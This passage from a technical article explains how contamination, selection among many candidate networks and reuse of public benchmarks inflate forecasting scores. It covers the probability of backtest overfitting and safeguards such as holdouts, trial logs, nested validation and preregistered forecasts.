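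Detecting contamination from a model's behaviour is still unreliable. A low error is weak evidence, because a smooth seasonal series is easy to forecast without having seen it. *TSFMAudit* (Li, Xie et al., 2026) instead fine-tunes the model briefly on the suspect dataset. If the error falls quickly while the weights barely move, the model may have been trained on the data before. The method compares this behaviour with that of four reference models that had no pretraining on time series. Its best version had a Matthews correlation of 0.125 with the documented training data, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.044 for the raw error. It also flagged fewer than 3% of cases on a benchmark released after the models, but a detector that rarely flags anything would pass that check too.

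Testing on data from after the model's release is more reliable. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested 13 forecasters from a forecast origin of 1 January 2026, after every pretrained model they tested had been released. Pretrained models ranked first in five of the seven groups of series. Theta, a classical method, ranked first on Danish electricity data, though the leading pretrained models were statistically tied with it. On exchange rates, no method was distinguishable from the seasonal repeat.

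The pretrained models' largest gain was on weekly Wikipedia page views, where the best pretrained model's scaled error was 28% lower than the best classical method's. Page views also make up most of TimesFM's training data. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore compared the TimesFM and Chronos models on the same series. TimesFM led Chronos by 0.53 ranks on Wikipedia and 0.09 elsewhere. The effect is small and comes from one forecast origin, and TimesFM might be good at page views for other reasons.

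A model's prior training on page views is a real advantage for someone who forecasts page views. But an average score dominated by the kinds of data the model was trained on misleads a user with, say, hospital admissions. That user needs a test on recent data from their own field.

### The best of 100 equal networks

Choosing the network with the lowest validation error can make it look more accurate than it is, even when no network has seen future data. Suppose 100 networks all have a true error of 0.40, and each validation error differs from it by independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The lowest of the 100 validation errors will be on average 2.51 standard deviations below the true error, or about 0.40 − 2.51 × 0.02 = 0.35, but the selected network's error on new data will still be 0.40.

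| Networks compared | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average amount by which the winner looks too good | 0 | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.031 | 0.050 | 0.065 |

Real networks share much of their validation noise, because an unusual week raises the error of all of them. If their validation errors have a correlation of ρ, the figures in the table are multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With ρ = 0.75, the best of 100 looks 0.025 too good instead of 0.050.

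Selection is still worthwhile when the networks' true errors differ. If those errors also have a standard deviation of 0.02, the winner looks about 0.071 better than the average network but is about 0.035 better on new data.

The number of candidates a researcher chooses among depends on how they select. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026), a review of tests of automated trading systems, gives the example of 12 configurations with five runs each. A researcher who compares the configurations by their mean over the five runs chooses among 12 candidates, while one who picks the best single run chooses among up to 60.

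### The probability of backtest overfitting

A backtest simulates how a trading strategy would have performed on past data. In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) proposed a way to measure whether choosing the best backtest helps. Their method needs only each candidate's performance over time, so it also works for forecasters. "In-sample" here means the data used to choose among candidates, not the data used to fit the weights.

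1. Make a table with one row per time period and one column per candidate, and enter each candidate's error. For forecasters, the periods should be held-out data that none of the networks trained on.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of consecutive blocks, for example 16.
3. List every way of choosing half of the blocks. For 16 blocks there are 12,870.
4. For each choice, find the candidate with the lowest average error on the chosen half.
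5. Rank that candidate among all N candidates on the other half, with 1 for the worst and N for the best, and divide the rank by N + 1, as fynance's *pbo* function does. Call the result ω.
6. Compute λ = ln(ω/(1 − ω)), which is zero when the candidate is at the median and negative when it is below.
7. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of the 12,870 choices in which λ is zero or less.

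If the 100 networks are equally good and their noise is independent, the best network on one half of the data is equally likely to rank above or below the median on the other half, so the expected probability is about 0.5. A value near 0.05 means that the best network on one half nearly always ranks above the median on the other. A value well above 0.5 can occur if different networks suit different parts of the record.

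The chosen forecaster can be good even when the probability is high. If all the networks have a skill of 0.40, the probability is about 0.5 and any of them is an acceptable choice. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* makes the same point about finance, where the probability is often mistaken for the chance of losing money. A low probability doesn't guarantee skill either, because adding very poor networks to the table lowers the median and makes it easier for the winner to beat.

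The method also ignores time order, so choosing on later blocks and testing on earlier ones counts the same as the reverse, which is doubtful for a drifting series. Each block must be long enough that errors in one block barely predict errors in the next. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) criticizes the strong correlation between the test halves. Two randomly chosen halves of 16 blocks share four of their eight blocks on average, so the 12,870 possible splits provide far less evidence than 12,870 independent tests would.

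### Tuning on public test sets

Selection also happens across a whole field when many researchers use the same test data. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, argue that long-horizon forecasting has become a contest over small reductions in average error on a few datasets and four fixed horizons. In their illustrative table, three recent methods have MSEs of 0.311, 0.312 and 0.312 on ETTm1 at 96 steps. They suspect that newer models increasingly specialize in these datasets, and they want papers to report when and why a model fails, in addition to its average error.

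Their paper reports no experiment, but a simple calculation supports part of its argument. If a team tries 20 variants of a model and chance moves each test MSE by an independent amount with a standard deviation of 0.002, the best variant looks about 0.004 better than it is, which is more than the 0.001 between those three methods. Choosing the datasets has a similar effect. According to a 2025 study that Meyer and colleagues cite, 46% of the models in a comparison could appear to be the best if someone picked four favourable test sets.

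However, the new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets described earlier showed that years of reuse had barely affected the ranking of image classifiers. Forecasting benchmarks are probably more vulnerable to reuse, because the original image test sets contain tens of thousands of separate photographs, while the ETTh1 test period has only 30 non-overlapping targets at a horizon of 96.

The standard split of ETTh1 leaves the last 3,020 hours unused, from late February to late June 2018, and these allow a partial check of published rankings. Readers can score a model's released weights on those hours, which include 31 non-overlapping 96-hour targets. The baselines need rescoring too, because the season differs from that of the usual test. A pretrained forecaster may also have trained on these hours.

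### Safeguards and their limits

The simplest safeguard is a final holdout period that nobody looks at until the work is finished. Bailey and colleagues list several weaknesses. If the data are public, the researcher has probably used them already. Even without opening the file, an experienced researcher knows roughly what happened, just as anyone modeling electricity demand today knows about the 2020 lockdowns. A holdout also takes the most recent data away from training, and a short one gives an uncertain score. Bailey and colleagues cite advice against using a holdout at all with fewer than 1,000 observations. It also works only once. If the researcher scores five networks on it and keeps the best, the winner's score is too good by about 1.16 standard deviations of the noise.

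A log of all trials shows how much selection took place. It should include failed candidates, changes made after seeing results, and decisions to stop searching. It should also record each candidate's error in every period, because average errors are not enough to calculate the probability of backtest overfitting. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), a study of trading strategies found by language models, uses software to check that its table of per-period results has exactly one column per logged trial. No log can cover the trials of other people who used the same data and whose published ideas shaped the new model.

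Nested validation measures the error of the whole procedure, including the selection of settings. The researcher holds out an outer block, chooses the settings using only the remaining data, scores the chosen network on the outer block, and repeats this for other blocks. Subramanian did this with five groups of patients, using a separate group of training patients in each round to choose between two sizes of GRU and two of transformer, and chose the smaller size in all five rounds. With 20 settings, five inner blocks and five outer ones, the search takes 500 training runs instead of 100. The outer score also becomes too optimistic if the researcher changes the procedure after seeing it and runs everything again.

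Forecasts recorded before the outcome is known give the strongest protection, since outcomes that don't exist yet can't leak or be used for tuning. The researcher fixes the weights, metric and baselines, then stores each forecast with a timestamp where nobody can edit it. This also exposes problems with late and revised inputs, because the model has to run on the data available at the time. Meyer and colleagues note that the M6 forecasting competition evaluated entrants this way on future asset prices.

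Someone can still record forecasts from 20 forecasters and publish only the best, so the register of forecasts has to be public or complete. Collecting outcomes also takes time. At a horizon of 96 hours, 30 separate outcomes take 120 days and cover at most two seasons. At 720 hours, they take almost two and a half years, and the developers will probably have replaced the model by then.
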